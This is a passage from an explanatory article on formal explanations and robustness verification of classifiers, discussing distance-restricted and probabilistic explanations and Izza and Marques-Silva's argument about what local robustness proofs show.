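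*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* considers the more drastic alternative of testing a set of features only against the samples in a data set. For m samples with n features, finding a subset-minimal explanation takes time proportional to mn² and needs no verifier. But the explanation can fail on a case outside the data set. In the paper's example, one set of features passes only because two particular feature values never occur together in the data, and it isn't sufficient over the whole feature space.

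Unlike La Malfa and Wu, Marques-Silva describes the restriction as trading an explanation's global validity for a local definition that existing robustness tools can handle. He and Huang also see a benefit, because the definition makes precise what other researchers loosely call a "local" explanation.

Which view is right depends on who will use the explanation. An engineer who wants to know which pixels could make a sign classifier fail under slight noise is asking about inputs close to the original image, so an unrestricted explanation would answer a different question. A rejected applicant who wants to know whether the bank would treat others the same way is asking about the rule the bank applies to all applicants. A restricted explanation is easier to compute but can't answer that question.

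Another way to shorten explanations is to make them probabilistic. Probabilistic explanations keep the full range of values but allow the prediction to change for a small share of the completions. Wu and colleagues object that this compromises the guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva doubt that the approach will scale to deep networks, and Izza and Marques-Silva planned in 2023 to propose distance-restricted explanations as an alternative.

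### What local robustness checks establish

Izza and Marques-Silva also question what proofs about individual inputs can show about a model. The class must switch somewhere on a straight line between two inputs with different classes, and every ball around the switching point, however small, contains inputs of both classes. Any non-constant classifier with real-valued features therefore has inputs at which it isn't robust at any radius.

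They illustrate this with a classifier trained on five values of a single feature. It switches class at about 0.6946, and the nearest training value is 0.7. Checking the training data would show that the classifier is robust for every radius below 0.0054, but at 0.6946 it isn't robust for any radius.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* concludes that checks on sampled inputs, like those in the annual verification competition, can't establish that a model is robust. The 2023 version calls this way of testing "misguided", while the 2025 conference version calls it "inconclusive". The 2025 version also reports using the verifier Marabou to search for pairs of nearby inputs with different classes. Marabou found a pair in about a tenth of a second for a small taxiway network and within a minute for a traffic-sign network, but timed out on two convolutional networks. Since the theorem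 guarantees that such pairs exist, the experiment mainly shows how quickly a verifier can find them.

The conclusion holds for claims about all inputs, but the paper also states that any classifier declared locally robust "is guaranteed not to be so". A local result concerns one input, so a switching point elsewhere doesn't refute it. Marques-Silva's 2024 survey itself says that local robustness can be decided correctly and only global robustness cannot. A switching point isn't a defect either, since a bank that grants some loans and refuses others must have a point where its decision changes.

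Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that what matters is how often real inputs fall close to that line. They answer that any estimate of the input distribution rests on a tiny fraction of the feature space, that unlikely inputs can still occur, and that there is no clear way to build a distribution into logic-based verifiers. These are good reasons to distrust a claim that a model is "99% robust", but they don't weaken a proof about a particular input.

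A distance-restricted explanation is such a proof, so the argument does not undermine it. Izza and Marques-Silva recommend using robustness tools to compute these explanations. The argument does weaken conclusions about a model that are drawn from explanations of sampled inputs. If the explanations of 100 test images average 180 pixels, the explanation of the next image may still need far more, just as applicant D's explanation needs three features while A's needs one.

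They also derive a new result: for some inputs, the explanation is never empty, however small the radius. An applicant with an income of 0.5, no savings and a debt of 0.5 scores exactly 1. The slightest fall in income or rise in debt leads to a refusal, while savings can only go up. The explanation is therefore {income, debt} at every radius, which is also the unrestricted explanation.
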